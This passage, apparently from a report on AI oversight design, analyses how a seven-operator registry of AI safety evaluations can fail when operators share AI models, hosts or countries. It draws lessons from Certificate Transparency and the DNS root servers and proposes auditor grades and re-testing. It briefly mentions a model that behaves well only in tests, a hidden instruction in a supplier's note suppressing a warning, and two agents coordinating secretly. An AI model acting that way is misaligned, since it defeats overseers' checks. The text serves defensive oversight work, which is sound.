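| Operators that the shared cause reaches | Unsound evaluations that the registry accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018% |
| 3 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 4.6% |

In the example registry, model M reaches five operators. If one of them switched to a review method with separate weaknesses, false acceptances would fall from 4.6% to 1.3%. Moving a second operator would cut them to 0.25%. This is more informative than the cause count, which would rise from one to two with the first move and stay there with the second. (The actual gain would be smaller, since the remaining operators would still find some evaluations hard.)

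Shared errors increase stoppages much less than they increase false acceptances. If each operator wrongly refuses 10% of sound evaluations, three or more will refuse the same one 2.6% of the time when their errors are independent, and about 5.1% of the time when a shared cause accounts for 4.6 of the 10 percentage points. A designer who watches only for delays could easily miss the effect of shared errors, because stoppages double while false acceptances become about 260 times as frequent.

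The 4.6% was calculated from an assumed 10% error rate and a correlation found in AI models that answered language questions, not measured in an audit. The figure is an upper bound on γ, the share of defects that every auditor is certain to miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander added that qualification after Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, showed that the same error rate and correlation could occur with a γ of zero.

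### What pairwise correlation cannot settle

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate Toeda's point with a model in which difficulty varies smoothly from one defect to the next and no shock occurs. It has the same 10% error rate and 0.44 correlation as the shared-shock model. Two auditors both miss a defect 4.9% of the time in either model, so comparing auditors two at a time cannot distinguish the models. Three auditors all miss a defect 4.65% of the time in the shared-shock model and 3.20% of the time in the smooth one. For nine auditors, the rates are 4.64% and 0.94%.

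| Model of seven operators, each wrong 10% of the time | Five or more wrong together | All seven wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.018% | 0.00001% |
| Shared shock, correlation 0.44 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Smoothly varying difficulty, correlation 0.44 | 5.0% | 1.3% |

The smooth model has no floor, so if every auditor had to agree, adding enough auditors would eventually catch almost every defect. Yet under a five-of-seven rule it produces slightly more false acceptances than the shared-shock model. The 4.6% is therefore an upper limit on defects that everyone misses, not on false acceptances in the registry. Other patterns with the same error rate and correlation give false-acceptance rates from about 3.5% to 6.4%.

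An average can be even more misleading when some operators' errors are more strongly correlated than others'. Suppose M's five users always make the same mistakes and the other two operators are independent of everyone. Ten of the 21 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other 11 have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.48, hardly above the figure for the judges. But this registry accepts every unsound evaluation that M's users misjudge, which is one in ten of all unsound evaluations. A designer should therefore check the full table of pairwise correlations for groups of five or more operators that err alike before calculating any average.

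Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture joint failure, because the chance of failing together changes from one input to the next. In a recent example, Chen's mathematics test, all the models failed together more often than the pairwise figures predicted.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure how often five operators are wrong together is to give them evaluations with known defects and count. Ordinary votes can't show this, because seven signatures look the same whether the evaluation is sound or everyone missed the defect.

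A test with planted errors could work as follows:

1. Somebody outside the seven operators prepares evaluation reports with defects of several kinds, such as altered scores, missing test runs or a conclusion that the results do not support.
2. They mix these with sound reports and, as far as possible, with the registry's normal work, so that operators don't know which reports are tests.
3. Each operator reviews the reports in its usual way, with its usual AI model, and records a verdict before it sees anyone else's.
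4. The designer counts how many planted defects got past one operator, two operators and so on up to seven, and how many sound reports each operator rejected.

The sound reports are necessary because an operator that rejected everything would catch every planted defect. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want at least three reviewers on each panel, because the shared-shock and smooth models don't differ for smaller panels. A registry with seven operators can read the rate it needs directly from the count for five or more.

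A fairly small test can reveal a serious problem. If the registry would accept 4.6% of unsound evaluations, the chance that 100 planted defects produce no false acceptance is less than 1%. Showing that a registry is very reliable takes a much larger test. If 300 planted defects all fail to get five signatures, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate of false acceptance is below 1%. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. Confirming the 0.018% false-acceptance rate that independence predicts would take about 17,000, even at 95% confidence.

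Seven operators can't carry out even 100 extra full audits if each one takes weeks. They could instead review short extracts with planted defects, and the designer could run the AI models alone on thousands of them. The models' results would show where M and N fail together, and a smaller test with staff would show how often people catch what the models miss. Reviewers of extracts don't have to find the right records, so the measured error rates will probably be lower than in full audits.

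Planted errors also represent only the defects that somebody thought of. Real defects that everybody missed make better tests, so whenever the registry discovers that it has accepted an unsound evaluation, it should test new models and new operators on that evaluation. The designer should report results separately for each kind of defect. If five operators together overlook 1% of altered scores but 30% of omitted test runs, the average depends on how many of each the designer planted. A developer that wants a bad evaluation approved will omit test runs, so the relevant figure in that case is 30%.

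## Writing independence and diversity requirements

Once a designer knows which shared causes could make operators fail together, the registry needs written rules to limit those causes. Two systems that support everyday internet use have had to write such rules. Certificate Transparency began with a definition of independence but dropped it. The operators of the internet's root servers have kept independence as a principle, but they publish too little for outsiders to check whether they are independent.

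### How Certificate Transparency works

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks the site's certificate, a statement signed by an organisation called a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. If an authority mistakenly issues a certificate for the bank's address to someone else, that person can pose as the bank, and the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the bank can look for any in its name that it did not request.

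1. The certificate authority submits a new certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The authority usually puts these promises inside the certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks enough promises from logs that the browser's maker recognises.

A dishonest log operator could sign a promise to publish a certificate and never do so. The operator could also fork the log, which means keeping two histories and showing the victim's browser the one with the false certificate and everyone else the one without it.

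Outside witnesses can detect a fork by asking for proof that each signed summary of the log's history extends the last one they saw, as witnesses do for the 1F916 Protocol Project's log of AI agents. A witness that sees only one of the two histories won't notice the fork, so witnesses also have to compare summaries with one another. If neither of two summaries extends the other, the log's signature on both proves the fork.

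This proof comes only after the event. Until then, users depend on at least one of the logs behind a certificate being honest, which is why Google, which makes the Chrome browser, wanted the promises to come from independent logs.

### The 2015 argument over Chrome's rule

Chrome's early policy counted the logs behind a certificate as independent only if they ran on separate infrastructure and nobody had administrative access to more than one of them. Google had suspended this requirement for certificates issued before July 2015 and asked instead for one promise from a Google log. On 1 May 2015, Sleevi proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to make the suspension permanent (*Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update*, 2015). Nobody could say whether two logs were independent if they used the same cloud host or internet provider, were in the same legal jurisdiction, or bought hardware from the same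 maker.

Sleevi's draft would also have let a certificate rely on Google's logs alone. When another participant, Jeremy Rowley, pointed out that Google could then log its own certificates only in its own logs, Sleevi called this a wording mistake. The intended rule required one log run by Google and one run by somebody else.

Sleevi named four dangers that independence was meant to reduce. Coercion is a government forcing a log to fork, collusion is two parties secretly agreeing to fork one, and compromise is an intruder taking over several logs through systems they share. Collapse is a log running so badly that Chrome has to stop recognising it. In a registry, the first three correspond to a false acceptance and the fourth to a stoppage.

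Sigbjørn Vik of Opera, whose browser is built on Chrome's open-source code, objected that Google's logs would become too big to fail. If they accidentally refused connections from Russia for a weekend, Russian certificate authorities could not issue working certificates during that time. Users also had only Google's word that its logs were independent of the others. Vik thought it more important for a log to be independent of the authority that issued the certificate, and wanted at least one log under a different government from the authority's. Authorities could declare which logs they had no ties to, and their auditors could check the declarations.

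Sleevi answered that Google already decided which authorities Chrome accepted, so requiring a Google log gave it no new power. An authority could show evidence of a tie to a log but could not show that no tie existed, and the auditors did not check for this. Two logs might have separate holding companies but the same board, or belong to a married couple. Ben Laurie, who argued on Google's side, ran a log on Amazon's cloud and asked which countries he should list for it. When Vik suggested any country where someone could access the signing key, Laurie asked about the governments that could coerce Amazon.

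Laurie also gave the best argument for the Google log, that it is hard to tell whether two logs are independent unless you run one of them and know that you don't run the other. But it was unclear which logs counted as Google's. Asked whether a log on Google's cloud did, Sleevi said yes. Peter Bowen then asked whether that log and one on another company's cloud would satisfy the rule. Sleevi said no, because one log had to be Google's own and the other independent of Google, and added, "Unfortunately, that reintroduces the I word." Laurie proposed letting Google decide.

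Sleevi and Laurie were right that nobody could enforce the old definition, because it required a single yes-or-no answer covering every possible tie. But Vik was right to object that its replacement made every certificate meant to work in Chrome depend on one company's logs.

A regulator that relies on a shared registry may likewise want a seat with a compulsory signature, which would guarantee one signature that it trusts. It could then also stop the registry on its own by withholding that signature, whatever the threshold. If the registry serves three countries, each regulator might want a compulsory seat. Vik foresaw a similar problem, in which Chinese, Russian and Norwegian browsers would each insist on a log from its own country.

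### The current rule

Until April 2022, Chrome required certificates to be recorded in at least one Google log. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that few organisations ran logs at first, and that several dishonest ones could have colluded to hide a certificate. In March 2021 Chrome began checking whether logs had recorded the certificates people met while browsing, as the log operators had promised. This made Google's own copy of every certificate less necessary. Ristić adds that Google's logs stopped being a single point of failure only "in theory", because the system still needed more operators.

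Today Chrome requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two of the promises must come from different operators, meaning operators with separate entries in Google's published list. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, an organisation that applies for an entry asserts that it is organisationally independent of all existing operators, and it must tell Google if that changes. Operators do not have to use different clouds, countries or hardware to count as different. Google can remove a log at any time for any reason.

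The rule therefore relies on operators' own declarations, which Sleevi had doubted in 2015. A weak rule is tolerable here because a log that cheats risks leaving signed proof that it did. A registry can protect its record the same way, with witnesses outside the seven operators. But if five operators misjudge a safety evaluation, no cryptographic proof will reveal it, so the rules about whatever shapes their judgment have to be stricter than Chrome's.

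Chrome attributes each promise a log signs to whoever ran the log at the time, so a later merger does not invalidate old certificates. A registry could usefully do the same by applying its rules to the operators as they were when they signed. Otherwise a takeover might cast doubt on years of sound entries.

### The internet's root servers

The Domain Name System translates names such as icann.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level is the root zone, a file that tells computers where to find the directories for endings such as .com and .de. Twelve organisations distribute this file through thirteen named servers, A to M. Verisign, an American company, runs two of them. The other operators include universities, government agencies, nonprofits and companies.

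RSSAC (2019), the committee that advises on these servers, stated that the operators must stay independent of one another and of any overarching organisation, government or community. This is meant to prevent capture, in which somebody who does not share the system's principles gains control of it. RSSAC distinguished four kinds of independence, and the right-hand column below gives an example of what each can prevent.

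| Kind of independence | What it can prevent |
|---|---|
| Organisational | One owner directing several operators |
| Financial | One funder threatening several operators |
| Architecture and engineering design | One software flaw disabling every server |
| Network operations and administration | One stolen password or mistaken command reaching several operators |

All twelve root server operators publish the same file from a single source, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. They don't vote on whether the file is right, so an error in it would reach all of them. Their independence protects mainly against stoppage and capture. SSAC (2025), a security committee in the same field, says the system is independent at many levels and has an exemplary record of availability. That record suggests that this kind of diversity works, although nobody has run a less diverse root system for comparison.

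Independence from governments is harder to define. *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* (a CircleID opinion piece, March 2026) notes that the US space agency NASA, the Department of Defense and an army laboratory run one DNS root server each. A single government could therefore give orders to a quarter of the operators. It would not control the system, since the other nine could carry on. The important measure is how many operators one government can reach, and the word "independent" does not express this.

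The same gap appears in the operators' reports on their technology. When Wessels (2025), in *Root server system technical diversity report published*, announced the first joint report, David Conrad objected that it listed the products in use but not how common each was, so all operators but one might be running the same operating system. John Heidemann replied that operators must weigh the benefit to the public against the help to attackers, and that exact figures would soon be out of date. Conrad proposed publishing shares without names, such as "OS A: 15%". The Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists three families of operating system and four name-server programs, but still gives no shares.

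Conrad's proposal suits a registry well. The registry could show the public that no cloud provider hosts more than two operators while keeping private which provider hosts which operator, though whoever enforces the rule would still need that information.

### Reforming the root server system

The operators' independence has also made it unclear who can hold them to account. RSSAC's *A Proposed Governance Model for the DNS Root Server System* (2018) started a reform meant to address accountability and funding. Nobody pays the operators for running the root servers, which can cost millions of dollars a year, according to slides by Huberman of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names.

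On 18 February 2026, a working group approved by consensus a new model for governing the root server system, which Verd (2026) sent to ICANN's Board in *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*. The model would create a council that could appoint and remove root server operators. Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* reports that the twelve operators would hold 12 of the council's 24 votes, and organisations that run domain endings would hold the other 12.

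The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards, objected in October 2026 that the model could not hold the operators accountable, yet offered them built-in funding and a practically guaranteed future. The board wants operators, domain registries and other groups to have equal weight, and an independent panel to hear appeals over appointments and removals. It also wants no organisation to vote twice, even one like Verisign that runs two root servers as well as .com.

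The opinion piece on CircleID criticizes the model from the other side, because the council could remove American government bodies. ICANN's Board was still examining the proposal in mid-October, according to CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance*.

The Architecture Board's concerns apply to an oversight registry. If the seven operators decided among themselves whether two of them were too closely tied, the tied operators would have two of the seven votes. Somebody outside the group should make that decision, and an organisation with several roles should count once.

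### Deriving a cap for each kind of cause

A *diversity requirement* limits how many operators may depend on the same cause. The designer only has to name a cause and count the operators it affects, without defining independence in general. The limit then follows from the approval threshold.

As before, *n* is the number of operators, *q* the threshold and *f* the number of Byzantine operators the registry should survive. Let *r* be the number of operators that a single cause affects. In the worst case, the cause affects none of the Byzantine operators, so *f* + *r* operators are either Byzantine or affected.

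A cause that misleads operators can produce a false acceptance if *r* + *f* reaches *q*. The cap is therefore *r* ≤ *q* − 1 − *f*.

If one cause silences *r* of the *n* operators, up to *f* of the rest may be traitors who refuse to sign. At least *q* operators must still sign, so *r* ≤ *n* − *q* − *f*.

If a cause lets someone use operators' signing keys, that person could get two versions of an entry accepted. To prevent this, at least one operator in both approving groups must be honest and in control of its key. Any two approving groups share at least 2*q* − *n* operators, so *r* must be at most 2*q* − *n* − 1 − *f*.

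| What the cause can do | Cap for five of seven | Cap with one traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead operators' judgment | 4 | 3 |
| Silence operators | 2 | 1 |
| Sign in operators' names | 2 | 1 |

A cause that can do several of these things gets the lowest cap that applies. A cloud provider can silence its customers and may be able to sign for them, so its cap is two. A country can forbid its operators to publish, so its cap is also two. An AI model mainly misleads operators, so its cap is four, but the cap falls to two if they cannot review without the model, because withdrawing it would silence them.

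A model that wrongly rejects sound work could also block an entry with only three users. The looser cap still seems reasonable for this error if staff can recheck a rejected evaluation without the model, because everyone can see that the entry is stuck, whereas a false acceptance gives no such signal.

The caps also determine how much variety the registry needs. If no host may serve more than two of seven operators, the registry needs at least four separate hosts, since three could cover only six operators. The same holds for countries. With one traitor the cap is one, so the seven operators would need seven hosts and seven countries. Seven hosts are possible if operators run their own servers, but few registries could find competent members in seven countries.

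Adding operators and raising the threshold is a more practical way to allow for a traitor. With ten operators, a threshold of seven and one traitor, the caps are five operators for misleading causes and two for the others. The cap of two requires at least five hosts and five countries.

### The repaired registry

The original registry breaks three of the caps for a five-of-seven rule. Five operators share model M, four share provider P, and four share country X. The version below complies with the caps.

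| No. | Operator | Country | Host | Method of review | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State institute | X | P | Model M | Own tests |
| 2 | State institute | Y | Q | Staff only | Company records |
| 3 | Nonprofit, money from foundation F | X | R | Model N | Own tests |
| 4 | Nonprofit, money from foundation G (new member) | Z | R | Model M | Company records |
| 5 | University | Z | Own servers | Staff only | Own tests |
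| 6 | Firm, fees from AI developers (new member) | W | Q | Staff only | Own tests |
| 7 | Firm, fees from AI developers | Y | P | Model N | Company records |

Reliance on country X was the most expensive problem to fix, because an institute or charity cannot easily move abroad. The registry therefore had to replace operators 4 and 6 with organisations in countries Z and W. Operator 3 moved from provider P to a new provider, R. Operators 3 and 7 switched from model M to model N, and operators 2 and 5 stopped using AI to reach their verdicts.

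No single host, country, funder or AI model now affects more than two operators. If P has an outage, the other five operators can still approve an entry, but only if all five are available. Models from different developers share many errors, so it is safer to count M and N as one cause. Counted that way, they affect four operators, which equals the cap.

The last column adds the operators' evidence, which the original table left out. Tests and company records can each mislead every operator that relies on them. But at most four operators now rely on each, so any five that sign will include at least one that relied on tests and one that relied on company records.

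The cause count rises from one to two. It cannot go higher with only two kinds of evidence, because at least four of the seven operators must receive the same kind, and one more mistake supplies the fifth signature.

### Turning the caps into rules

With a cap, the rules don't have to say whether two operators are "independent", but they still have to say what counts as the same host, country or owner. The cases that Chrome's definition failed to handle are a useful test for a draft.

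| Case raised in 2015 | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Same cloud host | Count the company that controls the machines, even if the operator rents them through a reseller. At most two operators each. |
| Same jurisdiction | Count every country that can order the operator or its key holders to act. At most two operators each. |
| Separate companies, same board | Treat them as one operator if the same people can appoint most of both boards. |
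| Owners who are spouses or business partners | Require each operator to declare such ties, and let an outside decision-maker judge whether they count as one. |
| Same hardware maker | Set no cap, but record the maker. |

The rule on countries needs a test for orders that cross borders. Vik proposed asking whether a foreign government's request would have to go through an independent court, where the recipient could object. Under that test, an extradition treaty would not make two countries one jurisdiction, but a country whose courts simply carry out a neighbour's orders would count as one jurisdiction with that neighbour.

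The list includes hardware to show that a registry can knowingly accept a shared cause of failure. There may be too few hardware makers for a strict cap, and a flaw in one maker's machines is less likely to lead to a forged entry than a stolen cloud password is. Stating this exception openly is better than having a broad ban on shared infrastructure that every operator breaks.

### What diversity costs

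Strict caps can leave too few eligible members. Suppose only twelve organisations can audit frontier models competently, and eight of them are in country X. If at most two members can come from X, only six organisations can join, which is too few to fill the registry's seven seats. Hosting requirements are easier to meet, but three providers dominate the cloud market, so the fourth arrangement will often have to be a smaller company or the operator's own servers, which may be less reliable or less secure.

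A registry that cannot comply at once will want a temporary exemption, and such exemptions can last longer than planned. Google's suspension of Chrome's independence requirement was supposed to end in July 2015, but the substitute rule lasted until 2022. An exemption should have an end date and a stated consequence, such as a higher threshold for entries accepted in the meantime.

Designers may also admit weaker operators for the sake of variety, which can still be worthwhile. In the shared-shock model, cutting the number of operators a shared cause can affect from five to four lowered false acceptances from 4.6% to 1.3% of unsound evaluations. If the registry achieves this by replacing one of the five with a newcomer that misses 30% of defects, three times as many as the others, the rate is 2.0%. The benefit disappears entirely only if the newcomer signs every evaluation.

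The weaker operator does more harm by blocking sound evaluations. If every operator wrongly refuses 10% of sound evaluations, independently of the rest, the registry blocks 2.6% of them. If one operator refuses 30% instead, the registry blocks about 4.5%. A less varied group of competent operators that check one another's objections is probably better than a more varied group that includes some unable to review evaluations competently. An organisation that cannot follow the evidence tends to copy one that can, and so adds no variety.

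Every additional operator that sees a developer's confidential records is another place where they can leak. If each holder has a 2% chance of a leak in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 13% with seven holders and 18% with ten. In the repaired registry, only operators 2, 4 and 7 rely on company records, which lowers the chance to about 6%. Developers are also more likely to accept deep access for three organisations than for seven. However, operators without access cannot judge an omission in those records, so the registry depends on those three to notice it.

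Finally, independent organisations take a long time to agree on rules. Verd counts 59 teleconferences, ten public meetings and four workshops over almost four years for the root server model, which is still not in force. IAB (2025) complained that the model lacked detail on accountability, and the Architecture Board's latest objections came a year later. Every cap adds definitions to argue about and reduces the number of eligible members, so a registry should set caps only for causes that could produce a false acceptance or a stoppage by themselves or with one traitor's help. In the example, those are hosts, countries, AI models and sources of evidence. A cap on universities would not help, because being a university is not a cause of failure.

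## Verifying independence and acting when it is lost

The table for the repaired registry describes seven operators on a single day. A takeover, a new grant or a software update could make the table wrong the next day without changing how the signatures look. At Ronin, Sky Mavis kept its permission to sign for Axie DAO for about three months after the need for it ended, until a thief used it. A registry therefore has to check an operator's independence before admitting it and at intervals afterwards.

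### Three grades and the lowest one

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander instead propose three grades, each from 0 to 3, for audits of AI agents and audits carried out by AI agents.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
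|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators, who review themselves | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and host | The audited system, which wrote the account |
| 1 | The same managers, through a second team | Shared tools, safeguards or host, with a different model version | The provider or host, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | The provider, but only by inventing records before it signs them and outsiders witness them |
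| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays it and guarantees access | No AI component, with a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone who wants an undeserved clean result can attack the weakest point. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor and guarantees its access, which earns a 3 for control. If the auditor runs the audited company's own model (0) on reports that the audited system wrote about itself (0), the overall grade is 0. The model will probably miss the same faults in the audit that it missed in the work, and the reports may leave out what the regulator most needs to know.

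If either party withholds details of its technology, the grade for shared technology cannot exceed 1. The auditor also has to record which software is actually running, since it can differ from its label. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety filter that had silently failed to load most of its rules.

### The seven steps

1. List the audited agent's tools, permissions and the systems it acts on, and do the same for any auditing agent.
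2. Map who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party. This sets the control grade.
3. Record the models, tools, safeguards and hosts that both parties are running. This sets the technology grade.
4. Trace the origin of every record on which the opinion will rest. The weakest record sets the evidence grade.
5. Test the system against a published list of threats, using technology at least one grade away from its own.
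6. Have a named person, never an AI system, decide on the opinion, with authority to withhold it.
7. Publish the opinion and all three grades, along with the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates if anyone has measured them.

Step 4 also requires the auditor to state what each record covers, because a truncated file can still have a genuine signature. A company that checks web pages found that 82 of the readings in its register might be incomplete, mostly because its software stopped reading at a fixed size.

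### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to an imaginary AI agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. The company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent that comes from the same model family and reads logs that the provider controls. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0.

They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, a log that somebody rewrites afterwards, and secret coordination between the two agents. They assume that the last two leave no usable trace in logs that the provider can change, so this audit never finds them.

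For the other two, they assume that 90% of the first agent's misses come from causes that the second agent shares (the beta factor), so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which lowers the figure to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%).

Nobody measured either input. If the shared portion ranges from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also ignores anything the human auditors would find through their own tests, so it is weak evidence of how well real internal audits work. It does show that a second agent adds little if it shares nearly all of the first agent's blind spots.

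### Testing the lowest-grade rule

The same model gives a detection rate for other arrangements. The last column shows the fault each arrangement is least likely to find and report, which is the one an attacker would choose.

| Arrangement | Three grades | Lowest | Detection of the hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
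| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, separate technology, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| External firm, another developer's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

Of two arrangements with an overall grade of 1, one detects the hardest fault 0% of the time and the other detects it 51.6% of the time, more often than an arrangement with a grade of 2. The lowest grade alone therefore cannot determine whether an arrangement passes.

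Ghanem and Al-Bander also compared ways of combining the grades across all 64 possible sets. Taking the lowest grade overstated the protection in 26.6% of them, and averaging did so in 92.2%. Multiplying the three grades overstated it in 15.6% and ranked the arrangements slightly better, but understated the protection more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade because it is easy to read and points to the weakest part of an audit.

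They have two further reservations. Nobody has shown that a 2 for control is equivalent to a 2 for technology, so redefining the levels on one scale would change overall grades even if no audit changed. The comparison also assumes that people reviewing their own work report none of the faults they find. If they report 20% of them, the average grade is better than the lowest grade at ranking arrangements by their worst case. A registry should publish all three grades and use the lowest mainly to reject arrangements with a 0.

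The scheme has a larger gap for shared oversight, because it compares each operator only with the company it audits, not with the other operators. Seven operators using the same review tools could all earn top grades, even though their cause count would be one. The registry therefore needs the caps as well as the grades.

The grades show a weakness in the repaired registry. Operators 2, 4 and 7 rely on company records, so their evidence grade is at most 1 if the developer can alter its own logs. The developer could raise that grade to 2 by sending signed summaries of its logs to outside witnesses as it writes the logs.

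### Expiry and re-testing

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu propose that test results for a group of reviewers expire after 30 days, when the group must pass again on fresh cases. The results expire immediately if a reviewer's model, software, document sources or tools change, if the reviewers become too slow or less capable than agreed, or if an outside audit finds that they approved something unsafe. Until the group passes again, it must use a stricter threshold or refer decisions to people. For seven operators, one of them possibly Byzantine, the stricter threshold would be six.

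Monthly re-testing is practical for AI models but not for staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the audit institute AVERI, suggests checking more often what changes faster. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, new releases and incidents as they happen, and a system's behaviour continuously. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of those assumptions fails.

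A registry could begin with the following schedule, in which only the 30 days come from He and Yu.

| What can change | Routine check | What ends an operator's clearance early |
|---|---|---|
| Review model and tools | Automated test every 30 days | A new version |
| Staff's ability to find defects | Planted errors all year | A false acceptance that the operator signed |
| Hosts, keys and permissions | Drill every quarter | A new host, or permission for someone else to sign |
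| Owners, funders and board | New declaration every year | A change of control |

The monthly test can be fairly small. Suppose 1% of planted defects normally get past both models M and N, and an update raises this to 5%. On 200 extracts, the expected number of joint misses rises from two to ten. An alarm set at six or more joint misses would detect the change in the first month about 94% of the time and would go off falsely about once in five years.

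Strict expiry can stop the registry. If the developers of M and N both release new versions in the same month, operators 1, 3, 4 and 7 lose their clearance, and only three operators can sign. Operators should therefore contract for fixed model versions, and those that share a model should switch versions one at a time.

### Reporting changes of control

Between checks, the registry depends on operators to report changes. California's new law gives registered auditors 90 days to report a change that makes their published details materially inaccurate, according to Mondaq. A registry that accepts one entry a week could accept a dozen in that time while two of its operators have the same owner. The parties to a sale know about it in advance, so operators should give notice before the sale closes. They should report a stolen key immediately.

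A government may forbid an operator to disclose an order. The operator can issue a monthly statement that it has received no such order, so that a missing statement is a warning. But a court might compel the operator to keep issuing the statement.

An operator can gradually become dependent on one client without any single event to report. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of annual fees. An operator with equal fees from six AI developers would receive almost 17% from each. Brundage's group suggests that AI auditing may need a higher limit, which seems reasonable if operators also publish the share of fees each client supplies.

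### Planted errors and outage drills

After a designer has planted errors to estimate false acceptance, the planting should continue as routine maintenance. If the registry would accept 4.6% of unsound evaluations, two planted reports a month would have about a 68% chance of revealing at least one false acceptance within a year. The number of operators that sign each planted report gives an earlier warning, because a defect that four operators overlook is one mistake away from entering the record.

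Whoever plants the test reports should give outside witnesses a sealed list of them beforehand. Otherwise, when a false report that wasn't planted is accepted, someone could claim it was only a test.

An outage drill checks whether the list of hosts is accurate. In the repaired registry, the organiser could disconnect provider P for a day and ask the other five operators to sign a test entry. If each is available on 95% of days, all five will be available on only 77%, so some drills will fail for ordinary reasons. But if operator 2, which uses provider Q, failed to sign while its staff were at work, that would suggest a hidden dependence on P. The drill should also try old keys and expired permissions, like the one the Ronin thief used.

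### Suspending and replacing an operator

If the registry suspends one operator, six remain. Five must sign, so the registry can lose one more operator and still have enough signatures. After two suspensions, every remaining operator has to sign.

Lowering the threshold to four can undo the caps. Suppose the registry suspends operator 2. Operators 1, 3, 5 and 6 all rely on their own tests, and under a threshold of four, those four could approve an entry without the others. A model that behaved well only in tests could then get past the registry, and the cause count would fall to one. It is better to keep the threshold at five and have reserves ready.

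A reserve operator must also fit the caps. A replacement for operator 2 could not come from country X or Z, or use provider P or R, because each already has two operators. It would also have to rely on company records, because a fifth operator relying on its own tests could complete an approving group. The registry therefore needs several reserves of different kinds, with access agreements already in place. Without these agreements, a developer could keep a replacement out by using the control over access that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes.

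A single entry with at least five signatures should cancel the old key and accept the new one. If both keys worked for a while, the registry would have eight possible signers and a threshold of five, which two Byzantine operators could exploit.

The registry should then recount the signatures on earlier entries, leaving out any the operator gave on or after the day it lost its independence, even if nobody noticed until later. An entry that still has six signatures stands, and an entry left with five needs another review.

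A planned departure is easier to handle. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body (an organisation that a member state authorises to assess products) must give at least a year's notice before it stops work, according to RGPD's *Article 36 Changes to notifications*. The same notice would give a registry time to train a reserve.

### Who checks, and who checks the checker

The outside body that rules on ties between operators could also run these checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a different auditor repeat it with the same access. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest kind of frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so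 the body could repeat only a sample.

A single checker for all seven operators would be a new shared cause of failure. A corrupt checker could not sign entries, but it could declare five operators independent when they secretly had one owner, or suspend three and stop the registry. Brundage and colleagues would have it funded from several sources, have several governments appoint and remove its board members, and fill much of the board from outside the AI and auditing industries.

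A registry can also divide the checker's powers. The checker could investigate and suspend one operator for up to 30 days, and a separate panel would decide on any longer suspension. Each year another organisation could repeat the checks on two operators. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies* describes a similar second layer in the EU, where the European Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body.

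Two bodies with different tasks do not check each other. For AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents, the AI Underwriting Company runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The audit firm Schellman (2026) collects the audit evidence, and neither repeats the other's work. The AI Underwriting Company also sells insurance for AI agents and, as The Decoder reports, helps to fund AVERI. A registry with the insurer as an operator and AVERI as its checker would have to treat the funding as a tie between them, even though an insurer pays for accidents and so has a good reason to want accurate audits.

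### What the rules require in late 2026

Current rules mostly address an auditor's ties to the company it audits. The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*) and bars it from consultancy that might conflict with its judgment (Springlex's *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies*). Providers of some high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a notified body a 3 for control, which seems generous because manufacturers normally choose and pay theirs. They add that the Act requires automatic logs but not logs that reveal tampering. In June 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

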